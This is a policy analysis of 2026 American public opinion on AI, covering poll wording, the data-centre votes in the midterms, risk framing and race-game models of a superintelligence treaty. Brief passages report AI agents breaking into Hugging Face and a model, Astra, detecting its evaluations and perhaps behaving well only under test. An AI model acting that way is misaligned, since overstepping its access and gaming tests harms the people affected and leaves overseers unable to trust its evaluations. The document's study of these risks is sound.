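News organisations asked November voters similar questions. Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026) reports that only about a quarter of voters in the AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 people, called AI a "crucial" factor. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports 56% from an NBC exit poll, but that figure includes people who called AI and data centres a "major" factor.

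| What pollsters asked in 2026 | Who answered | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Name the country's most important problem, with no list (Gallup, September) | Adults | 1%, for computers and technology in general |
| Was AI a "crucial" factor in your vote? (Boston 25 News, November) | Voters | About 25% |
| Is AI "very important" to your vote? (Pew Research Center, October) | Registered voters | 44% |
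| Were AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor? (Engadget, November) | Voters | 56% |

The two November figures probably come from the same survey, so a journalist could have used either to describe the same voters. The 56% also includes people who care about a data centre's effect on their electricity bill but not about AI itself. Gallup's question is the hardest test, because respondents have to name AI unprompted and consider it more important than almost everything else. A campaigner and an opponent can therefore both be truthful when one says that AI mattered to most voters and the other that almost nobody considers it the country's main problem.

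Wording also affects support for restrictions. According to iDNES.cz, about half of Republicans opposed new data centres in the United States, but a clear majority opposed them in their own area. Donald Rugg's *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941) reported that 62% of respondents said no when asked whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should "forbid" them, although both answers support the same policy. Support for a ban on superintelligence may therefore be lower in a poll that asks whether governments should forbid it than in one that asks whether they should allow it.

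### Why agreement produces little pressure

Some people agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser showed this in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions were. In a similar group that heard the reverse, about 57% agreed that social conditions were more to blame. Offering balanced choices, such as "too fast", "about right" and "too slow", reduces this problem, but asking whether people support a proposed safety law does not.

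People also answer questions about subjects they have never considered. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third gave an opinion. Superintelligence is more familiar, if only from films, but few respondents have probably thought about the downsides of a ban. Their support could fall once opponents start advertising against it.

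Many people expect AI to harm others more than themselves. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of American workers told Gallup they feared technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. That was still far below the 65% of adults who saw a high risk of mass job losses. The questions differ, since the first was about technology and put only to workers, while the second was about AI and put to all adults. Still, people who expect only others to lose their jobs have less reason to change their vote than people who fear for their own.

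People who are personally worried about AI may not know what to do about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he was mainly concerned about AI taking jobs, including his own. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, but said there was nothing he could do to control the technology. Voting is a weak way to express a worry if neither party seems to have an answer. In the same poll, Fortune reported, few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

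Low salience doesn't fully explain the lack of pressure. Abortion scores about the same as AI on the measures above, yet it has dominated entire American campaigns. In September, 1% of Gallup's respondents named abortion as the most important problem, and 46% of Pew's registered voters called it very important to their vote. In November, four states voted on abortion measures, and voters in three chose to preserve access, according to KIOS's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026). Groups on both sides have had decades to recruit members, rate politicians and punish those who disagree with them. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have far fewer such groups and no long record of defeating politicians. They could probably gain influence by organising a committed minority, without making AI the main concern of most voters.

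### Data centres in the November midterms

Several winning candidates in 2026 made data centres a major theme. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran an advertisement calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers". According to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Brown won by 50% to 45.1% in a state that Trump had carried three times. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, wanted an immediate moratorium on data centres. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, also spoke out on the issue.

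Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, wanted a "conditional moratorium" on data centres. According to UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*, companies could build them if they paid all the utility costs and employed only union labour. Neither condition would limit which AI systems a company could train.

It's difficult to tell how many votes the issue moved. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, draws on their August poll of 1,000 adults. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But voters who already preferred a Democrat may have adopted that candidate's view of data centres, rather than choosing the candidate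 because of it. Keith Durkin, an Ohio professor whose institute found similar opposition there, also urged caution about drawing causal conclusions.

Voters had plenty of reasons besides AI to reject Republicans. About nine in ten told the AP Voter Poll that the cost of living was a crucial or major factor. More than half called government corruption crucial, about twice the share who said the same of AI (Boston 25 News, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026). When CBS News (2026) asked voters to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

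Republican candidates' behaviour before election day is better evidence of political pressure. Trump strongly supported data centres and said that communities without them would be poor. Talking Points Memo noted that many of his party's candidates nevertheless distanced themselves from unrestricted construction. They were willing to disagree with him because they feared losing.

### Why almost every local measure passed

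Counts of the November ballot measures range from nearly 40 to 45, because trackers worked at different times and used different definitions. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 in ten states, of which 40 produced new limits or requirements. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a Ballotpedia tally for the whole year, in which voters favoured more limits on 46 of the 47 decided measures. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a rule requiring extra review of large industrial projects.

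Some measures were severe. Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio banned data centres with 76% and 77% of the vote. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). But National Law Review, writing for developers, pointed out that many others were modest. Some applied only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts, and some paused construction for just 180 days. Voters who would never support a permanent ban might accept a pause.

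A data centre burdens its neighbours, while most of its users live elsewhere. Residents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland, and can vote against a site without giving up the AI services they use. They also tend to feel strongly. In Gallup's May survey, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% opposed it strongly (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

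But these votes were not a random sample of American towns. More than half the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so many votes took place where opponents had already organised. A town where most people welcomed a data centre would have had little reason to hold a vote. Data Center Resistance, which campaigns against data centres, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is roughly true, the spending did not overcome local opposition.

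### Opposing a data centre is not opposing superintelligence

The August survey in Talking Points Memo asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight percent mentioned harm to the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry, and the quoted example was about better regulation and proof of safety, not extinction.

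The two attitudes are still related. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. People who dislike AI in general may be less willing to accept a data centre nearby, even when they give other reasons. But that dislike could come from fear of unemployment or fake videos as easily as from fear of superintelligence.

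Companies can satisfy many opponents of data centres without slowing AI. They can pay for new power lines, use less water or build farther from houses. They can also move to the next county or to another country, and superintelligence built there would be just as dangerous. Many local limits together could make computing power scarcer and more expensive, which might slow development somewhat. The limits would also help companies that already have approved sites by reducing their competition.

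The November votes give supporters of a superintelligence ban evidence that a politician can oppose the AI industry and win, and a list of people who have already organised a successful campaign. But it would be a mistake to count the votes as 40 victories for the ban, because someone who wants to ban superintelligence might not object to a data centre that runs ordinary AI for hospitals.

### What a rise in salience would look like

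Gallup's table has a row for "advancement of computers/technology" but none for AI. Technology stood below 0.5% in July 2026 and at 1% in August and September, the latest month in the table. With a sample of about 1,200, 1% is roughly a dozen people, so that rise could be chance. September's interviews began on the first of the month and probably missed much of the reaction to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Gallup may also record some worries about AI in other rows. For example, it could count a person who says AI is taking jobs under unemployment.

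Other issues in 2026 show how quickly salience can rise. Mentions of immigration rose from 10% in January to 20% in February, then fell to 8% by May. FOX 29's *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is* notes that the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% that month to 8% in April and fell to 3% by July, although mentions of the war later rose again. These declines resemble the loss of interest that Downs described.

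Concern about AI would have clearly increased if AI had its own row in Gallup's table and a reading of at least 5% for several consecutive months. That threshold is a judgement, but one high month after an accident would be weak evidence of lasting pressure. A July copy of the Metaculus forecasting page *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* showed an estimate of 11.7% for January 2028, based on 96 forecasters. That would make AI about as salient as immigration was in September 2026.

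Even then, pollsters would need to ask people what worries them about AI. If most were worried about jobs, Congress would have a strong reason to protect workers but could still ignore superintelligence.

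## Does the way the danger is described change support?

People who read that AI could wipe out humanity rate that danger slightly higher immediately afterwards. There is much less evidence that such warnings lead people to support a treaty or a ban. Support seems to depend heavily on the alternative. In one June 2026 poll, 63% supported a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when it was mandatory safety standards.

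### Six frames and their remedies

A frame is a description of an issue that singles out a cause, victims and a remedy. For example, "AI may kill everyone" and "AI may take your job" can be warnings about the same company, but the two dangers would require different laws.

| Frame | Typical users | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | MIRI, ControlAI | A worldwide ban or halt |
| Loss of human control | Andy Burnham, Dario Amodei | Independent tests, and a power to block unsafe systems |
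| Corporate power | Academic critics, civil rights groups | Labour law, audits, public or community control of AI |
| Jobs and children | Workers, parents and the politicians who want their votes | Retraining, job protection, limits on chatbots for minors |
| A race with China | Scott Bessent, security officials | Faster development, export controls on chips |
| Inevitable progress | Technology investors | Little or no regulation |

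Describing the danger as extinction makes the most direct case for global governance, because everyone is a potential victim and any capable country could cause the disaster. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues from the risk of extinction that no country has an interest in building superintelligence. Describing the danger as job loss doesn't make the case for global governance, because a government can retrain its own workers without other countries' agreement.

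*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. MIRI's manifesto calls for international coordination and an off switch. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's treats regulation itself as the danger. The manifesto from DAIR, a research institute that studies harm to marginalised communities, wants those communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. The paper criticises all three for presenting the future as fixed, which it says leaves little room for ordinary, adjustable regulation. This criticism seems unfair to supporters of a ban, who deny that superintelligence is inevitable.

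*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) identifies three main disputes about AI, based on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals. One is whether to slow AI down or speed it up, and another is whether an AI system is a passive tool or something like a mind. These two are probably connected, because a person who thinks of AI as a tool will find it hard to imagine losing control of it.

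### What newspapers emphasise

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 8,924 articles about AI that 12 English-language news organisations published between January 2022 and September 2024. They used two language models to extract the moral of each article, and grouped many of the morals under caution or innovation. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles than in those from China, India and the Middle East.

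Most of that gap reflects how negative North American news is in general. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for the tone of each article, the gap fell to 5.0 points. They estimated that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8% of articles on other subjects in the same newspapers. The data end well before the incidents of 2026, and English-language newspapers are a poor guide to what most people in China read.

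Piper and Pearman's "caution" category covers biased software as well as extinction. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) separates the risks and finds that outlets across several countries emphasize socioeconomic and environmental risks most, so newspaper readers have probably seen more about jobs and electricity than about human extinction.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

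Critics of describing AI as an extinction risk often claim that it makes people care less about harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, or to a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

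The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. These effects are reliable but small, about 6% or 7% of the scale's length. On a ten-point scale, the third experiment found a rise of 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

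The experiments offer little evidence that extinction stories distract people by making them less concerned about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read such stories rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after correction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so an occasional stray result is to be expected. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such drop, and people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

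The experiments are good evidence that people can worry about both at once, but they don't answer O'Shaughnessy's objection about officials' limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, cites the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

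Critics also complain that extinction talk creates hype, which attracts investment and speeds up the harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

### Jobs and children persuade more people

Even if warnings about extinction do no harm, they may be a poor way to recruit supporters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest overall, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

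Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming dependent on a chatbot but has no experience of a machine takeover to draw on.

This method ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Without a control group, the test can't show that any message changed anyone's mind. Respondents judged which messages would move them to act, for example by signing a petition, but they didn't have to sign one. The researchers, who work for organisations that specialise in campaigns and public communication, wanted to find the most useful message, not to measure support for a treaty.

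Their proposed strategy is to mobilise people over everyday harms and so create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. They did not test whether concern about everyday harms would create that demand, and their focus groups give reason to doubt it. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Even a worker who did become politically active could be satisfied by a retraining programme, which would not reduce the larger risks.

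### A real incident made catastrophe easier to believe

In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in which liberal and conservative men and women used dials to show their reactions as they listened to scripted messages. The first script cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei about catastrophe. It was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

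For the second round, the consultants replaced the executives with an account of the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed future catastrophes as scaremongering. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation, because the break-in gave participants a real example, which the extinction frame had lacked.

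But this isn't a controlled comparison. The consultants also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an open acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction. They published no figures. They were looking for a message in favour of safety rules, so their version of the opposing case may have been weaker than one an AI company would pay for. Participants found that version's promises about health, food and economic growth hard to believe.

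Engagious also found that people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch". Campaigners for such rules may not need to warn of extinction. None of the six was a ban on superintelligence, which is much harder to justify without a danger on that scale.

The China frame had a less predictable effect. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Politicians usually make this argument to oppose regulation, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

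### Longer messages, weaker designs

A longer argument might have a larger effect than a headline, which takes seconds to read. In March 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments. Soares also took questions from the audience.

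Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people, about half the audience, who completed surveys before and after the event. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one afterward, and six gave a lower one.

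Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The arguments may have been new to the first group, or the experts may have already heard good replies to them, but ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

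The audience was also unusual. People who choose to spend an evening at a talk with that title are already interested, and their starting median was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. There was no control group, so some of the change could come from answering the same question twice, or from a wish to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. The speaker also co-wrote the paper. Participants were not asked about a ban. They had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without interference, so someone who expected regulation to work could still give a high number.

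The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has used similar before-and-after surveys to study the effects of media coverage. The first was Georgiadis's study of the American and Dutch public (2023). In the follow-up, *AI x-risk in the news*, people rated their concern from 0 to 10 before and after an article or video. Participants in this kind of survey can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. One reader of the first study warned that the survey platform, Prolific, attracts educated liberals. Hoes and Gilardi also used Prolific, but balanced their samples by gender and ideology.

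### From alarm to a treaty

Frightening people may not be enough to make them support a remedy. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation that tested different emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. The dissertation found that fear and a credible message were key to raising people's sense of risk. Convincing them that regulation would work seemed even more important for gaining their support for it. If that holds for treaties, explaining how inspectors would count chips could win more support than describing the catastrophe again.

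*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute poll mentioned at the start of this section, also suggests that support depends more on the policy proposed than on how the danger is described. Its 1,007 respondents, all likely American voters, chose between pairs of policies. The Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, recruited them from opt-in online panels.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
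|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Many people who choose a ban over no regulation therefore object to having no rules, and switch when offered a milder option. But the poll described the milder option as standards with guardrails that would stop AI from evading human control. MIRI argues for a halt on the grounds that nobody knows how to build such guardrails. A voter who believes the guardrails would work has no reason to want a ban, and the poll didn't ask what voters would choose if they thought the standards would fail.

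In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The temporary ban has a similar condition, since it would last until research proved more powerful systems safe. Part of the gap between 82% and the ban's 21% comes from the threshold, because the ban would apply to anything more powerful than today's AI. Much of the rest probably comes from the format, since the 82% were agreeing with a statement that mentioned no downsides or alternatives. Both figures come from the AI Policy Institute, so campaigners and opponents could each quote the one that supports their position.

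The few randomised tests about international agreements are very small. Two of them had 39 and 40 American participants. One asked people whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligence, and the other asked them to imagine being president and deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation, but samples that small can reliably detect only very large effects. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* used a similar crisis with 42 people from a LessWrong channel, but it asked how likely the United States and China were to cooperate, not whether participants wanted them to.

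### Is the fear a form of marketing?

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that talk of superintelligence serves the companies that claim to be worried about it. In his view, executives who warn of godlike AI make themselves look like the only people able to protect us from it. The warnings also make the product seem more valuable, since a company that might build humanity's last invention can ask investors to overlook ordinary losses. A predicted arrival of human-level AI in five to twenty years is near enough to justify spending now but too distant for anyone to be held to account. Slowing down also looks irresponsible if a rival will build it anyway.

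O'Sullivan points to November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which was supposed to put humanity's interests first, dismissed Altman. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside their concern for humanity when it conflicts with profit. He also argues that politicians plan for machines that don't exist while neglecting warehouse workers managed by software and people paid little to view violent and abusive material so that AI systems can learn to filter it.

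If the warnings were mainly marketing, we would expect executives to ask for rules that put little burden on their own companies. Altman's 2023 request for licences that would cover only future systems fits this well. Amodei's November 2026 proposals fit less well, because letting the government block unsafe models and requiring waiting periods between models could both delay Anthropic's products.

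Other evidence is closer to what O'Sullivan would predict. Anthropic had backed only one federal bill, by Charlie Bullock's account, and OpenAI proposed a cap on intelligence without specifying the level or who would enforce it. The White House accord isn't legally binding, and none of the chief executives who signed it has asked for a ban. Expensive tests could also hurt small competitors more than large companies. These requests suggest that some executives would accept a slower race as long as they stay in it. That goes further than marketing would require, but not nearly as far as their warnings seem to imply is needed.

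Fear is also an unreliable way to sell AI to the public. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a five-country survey in which 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. The executives' warnings did not persuade the conservatives in Engagious' focus groups. Investors may be more receptive, but Andreessen, one of the best-known technology investors, attacks such warnings instead of repeating them.

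A claim can also be true even if the person making it profits from it. Hinton and Bengio have given similar warnings without running an AI company, and the Hugging Face break-in happened regardless of who profits from discussing it. O'Sullivan's argument is a good reason to discount what executives say about the danger and to look for independent evidence, but it isn't a reason to reject limits on AI. He proposes limits himself, including proof of safety before a system is released and international agreements on the most dangerous research, and a supporter of a superintelligence treaty could accept both.

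### How long the effects last

Kestin and Soares measured opinions on the same evening as the talk, and Hoes and Gilardi measured them in the same survey that presented the headlines. Neither study can show whether any change in opinion lasted even a month.

Research on other subjects suggests that the effects of brief messages fade. In a 2006 experiment, the campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry ran about $2 million of advertising in randomly chosen places and weeks. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) found that the television advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effects soon disappeared. A single alarming headline about AI is unlikely to have a longer-lasting effect. Months of news coverage might, because it would keep renewing the effect.

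The effects of conversations can last longer. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) studied doorstep conversations of about ten minutes in South Florida, in which canvassers asked people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. They also increased support for a law against discrimination, and support stayed higher after voters saw opposing arguments. But the exercise worked by connecting the issue to people's own experience, which is difficult to do with superintelligence.

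Opposing arguments will matter more if a ban gets close to becoming law. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) found that when people hear both sides of an issue, the stronger argument tends to persuade them, and repeating a weak one does little to help. Supporters of a ban have mostly tested their messages without serious opposition. Kestin challenged Soares, but as a moderator, and before an audience that had come to hear Soares. An industry campaign would probably focus on lost medical advances and China, and offer voters mandatory standards as the reasonable alternative.

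## Why do leaders who accept the danger still not agree to limits?

A leader can believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and still refuse to stop building it, because stopping alone doesn't remove the danger if a rival carries on. So even when politicians can support limits without embarrassment, they may not agree to a treaty. Wider acceptance of limits would make it easier to win the votes a treaty needs in the US Senate, but catching a country that cheats would still be difficult.

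### Racing as a rational choice

The usual case against a moratorium treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries, each of which can race or stop. Racing brings victory if the rival stops, and stopping brings defeat if the rival races. Each country is therefore better off racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both stopped.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May, argue that this reasoning leaves out a cost. Losing control of a superintelligence would harm the country that built it as well as its rival, so a government that fears this enough has a selfish reason to stop. In their model, a country's expected payoff is

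EU = P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s′*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s′*)*C*].

Here *s* is the country's own safety level and *s′* is its rival's. A country that pauses has a safety level of 1, and one that races has 0.85, meaning that if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built. Winning safely is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from losing control, measured on the same scale. *W* is the winner's advantage. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 it does as well as the winner. Racing also makes a country faster. When technological uncertainty is low (0.1 in the model), two equal countries each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice, but if only one races, it wins 82% of the time.

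When *W* is 1 and the countries are equal, the formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Once *C* reaches about 1.6, a country does best to pause if its rival pauses. Once *C* reaches about 8.9, it does best to pause even if its rival races. Both countries therefore race below the first threshold and pause above the second. Between the thresholds, each wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. A large lead changes the pattern. If *C* is 2, a country with an 88% chance of winning on equal terms would pause even while its rival raced, and the rival would race in the hope of overtaking it.

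Both thresholds fall when losing is less terrible, to about 0.8 and 5.9 at *W* = 0.7. A believable promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore make a pause attractive to governments that fear catastrophe less.

The higher threshold depends on the model's questionable assumption that a country that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first. That sounds more like careful development than a moratorium. If a country that stops can't win, and the loser gets nothing, then stopping alone isn't worthwhile at any value of *C*, because the rival's system carries the same 15% risk either way.

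Roussel and colleagues also think governments increasingly recognise the harm that losing control would cause. Their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety but not Trump's revocation of it. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban.

### A worked example

In a simpler game, with invented payoffs, a country that stops cannot win. Two equal countries each choose whether to race or stop. Winning is worth 10, losing −10, and each gets 0 if both stop. A country that races alone has a 10% chance of losing control and otherwise wins. If both race, they take more risks, so the chance that one loses control is 15%. Otherwise, each is equally likely to win. If either loses control, both get −*C*.

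| Your choice | Rival's choice | Your payoff | *C* = 60 | *C* = 120 | *C* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Stop | 9 − 0.1*C* | 3 | −3 | −11 |
| Stop | Race | −9 − 0.1*C* | −15 | −21 | −29 |
| Race | Race | −0.15*C* | −9 | −18 | −30 |

If *C* is 60, leaders think a catastrophe would be six times as bad as victory would be good. Each country still does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with −9 when they could have had 0 by both stopping. Once *C* passes 90, a country does better to stop if its rival stops. Once *C* passes 180, it does better to stop even if its rival races, because a second racer adds too much risk.

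The probability of losing control matters as much as the harm it would do. If a leader thinks a lone racer has a 1% chance of losing control, *C* would have to reach 990 before that leader joined a rival that had already stopped. Two leaders who agree that extinction would be terrible can therefore still disagree about whether to race.

Suppose neither country can see whether the other has stopped. If *C* is 100, a leader should stop only if the chance that the rival is secretly racing is below 20%. If *C* is 120, that threshold rises to 50%. A leader who fears catastrophe more can tolerate more doubt about the rival, but too much doubt can still restart a race that neither side wants.

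Inspections would also reduce the reward for cheating. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheating country early enough for the other to resume racing on equal terms, the level of *C* at which stopping honestly is the better choice falls from 90 to 36. With an 80% chance, it falls to about 13. Good inspections could therefore let two governments stop even if both fear superintelligence much less than MIRI does.

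Real governments are more complicated than players in a game. Roussel and colleagues expect that involving more countries would make a stable pause harder, and point out that an American president also has to win elections. A choice that benefits the country over twenty years may therefore hurt the governing party's election chances within four years.

### Inspections that neither side trusts yet

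Jeremie Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which in 2024 published the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government. He said on the podcast *Doom Debates* that the United States doesn't yet have the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. MIRI's plan to count and monitor chips is one attempt to provide that technology.

Better technology might not be enough. Anton Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an essay apparently from 2025, argues that both great powers would find inspections too politically damaging to accept. Outsiders might need access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, or at least to figures such as how much computation its training took. Governments increasingly regard these as strategic secrets. Chatham House, a London think tank, also says that China can't accept outside access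 to weights and training processes.

Recent accusations of theft have made agreement on limits harder. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of systematically extracting capabilities from American models, a practice called distillation. China's commerce ministry replied that many AI companies do the same. An American official who believes the accusation would probably regard a Chinese inspector in an American laboratory as a spy.

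The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, goes further and predicts that Beijing would sign an AI agreement to cheat. It argues that courts would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own members did not. It compares this to German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. But Soviet compliance depended partly on inspections. The Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which did not provide for inspections, but destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under a 1987 treaty that did.

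An agreement that let companies continue as long as their models passed safety tests would be even harder to verify. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that when researchers tested OpenAI's model Astra, it could detect that it was being tested about half the time. A model that detects a test may behave well only during the test. Counting chips avoids this problem but reveals little about what a model can do.

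### Sixty-seven senators

Jeremie Harris gave a simpler reason for calling a treaty a "non-starter", which is that the Senate would have to approve it. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, or 67 if all 100 vote. In 2012 the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities failed even though the Senate voted 61–38 in favor. The Democratic majority elected in November 2026 is far short of 67, and a president must submit a treaty before the Senate can vote on it.

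The Harrises also interviewed experienced arms-control negotiators for *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. The Harrises present this as a forecast of what happens if the status quo continues. They expect Trump and Xi to make an emergency deal directly if a rogue AI kills many people, and they want the United States to work out beforehand how to enforce such a deal. Negotiators know better than most people how long a treaty takes and what senators demand. But they learned this before any comparable accident had happened, so their experience is a weaker guide to what leaders would do after one.

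A US president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement or a political commitment instead of a treaty, but these are also easier to abandon. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. A Chinese leader who gave up years of AI development in return for an American president's promise would have reason to worry that the next president might abandon it.

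Formal arms control treaties are already in decline. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) doubts that governments can rebuild the old treaty-based approach, but points out that concern about AI has already produced modest progress outside it. That is some reason to look for other kinds of agreement, though those reached so far have been weak. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that what Washington and Beijing agreed to in September included no enforcement or verification.

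### Companies and their money

Companies face a smaller version of the same game. As Rodriguez explains, a company that holds back a model for a week gives its rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. A pause will set a company back further as AI does more of the research. OpenAI estimates that its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If a rival's agents could do all the research, a company that paused for a month might fall several months behind.

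A national law could solve this problem within one country by slowing every company at once. Companies therefore have a reason to want a law, but also a reason to spend money to keep it weak.

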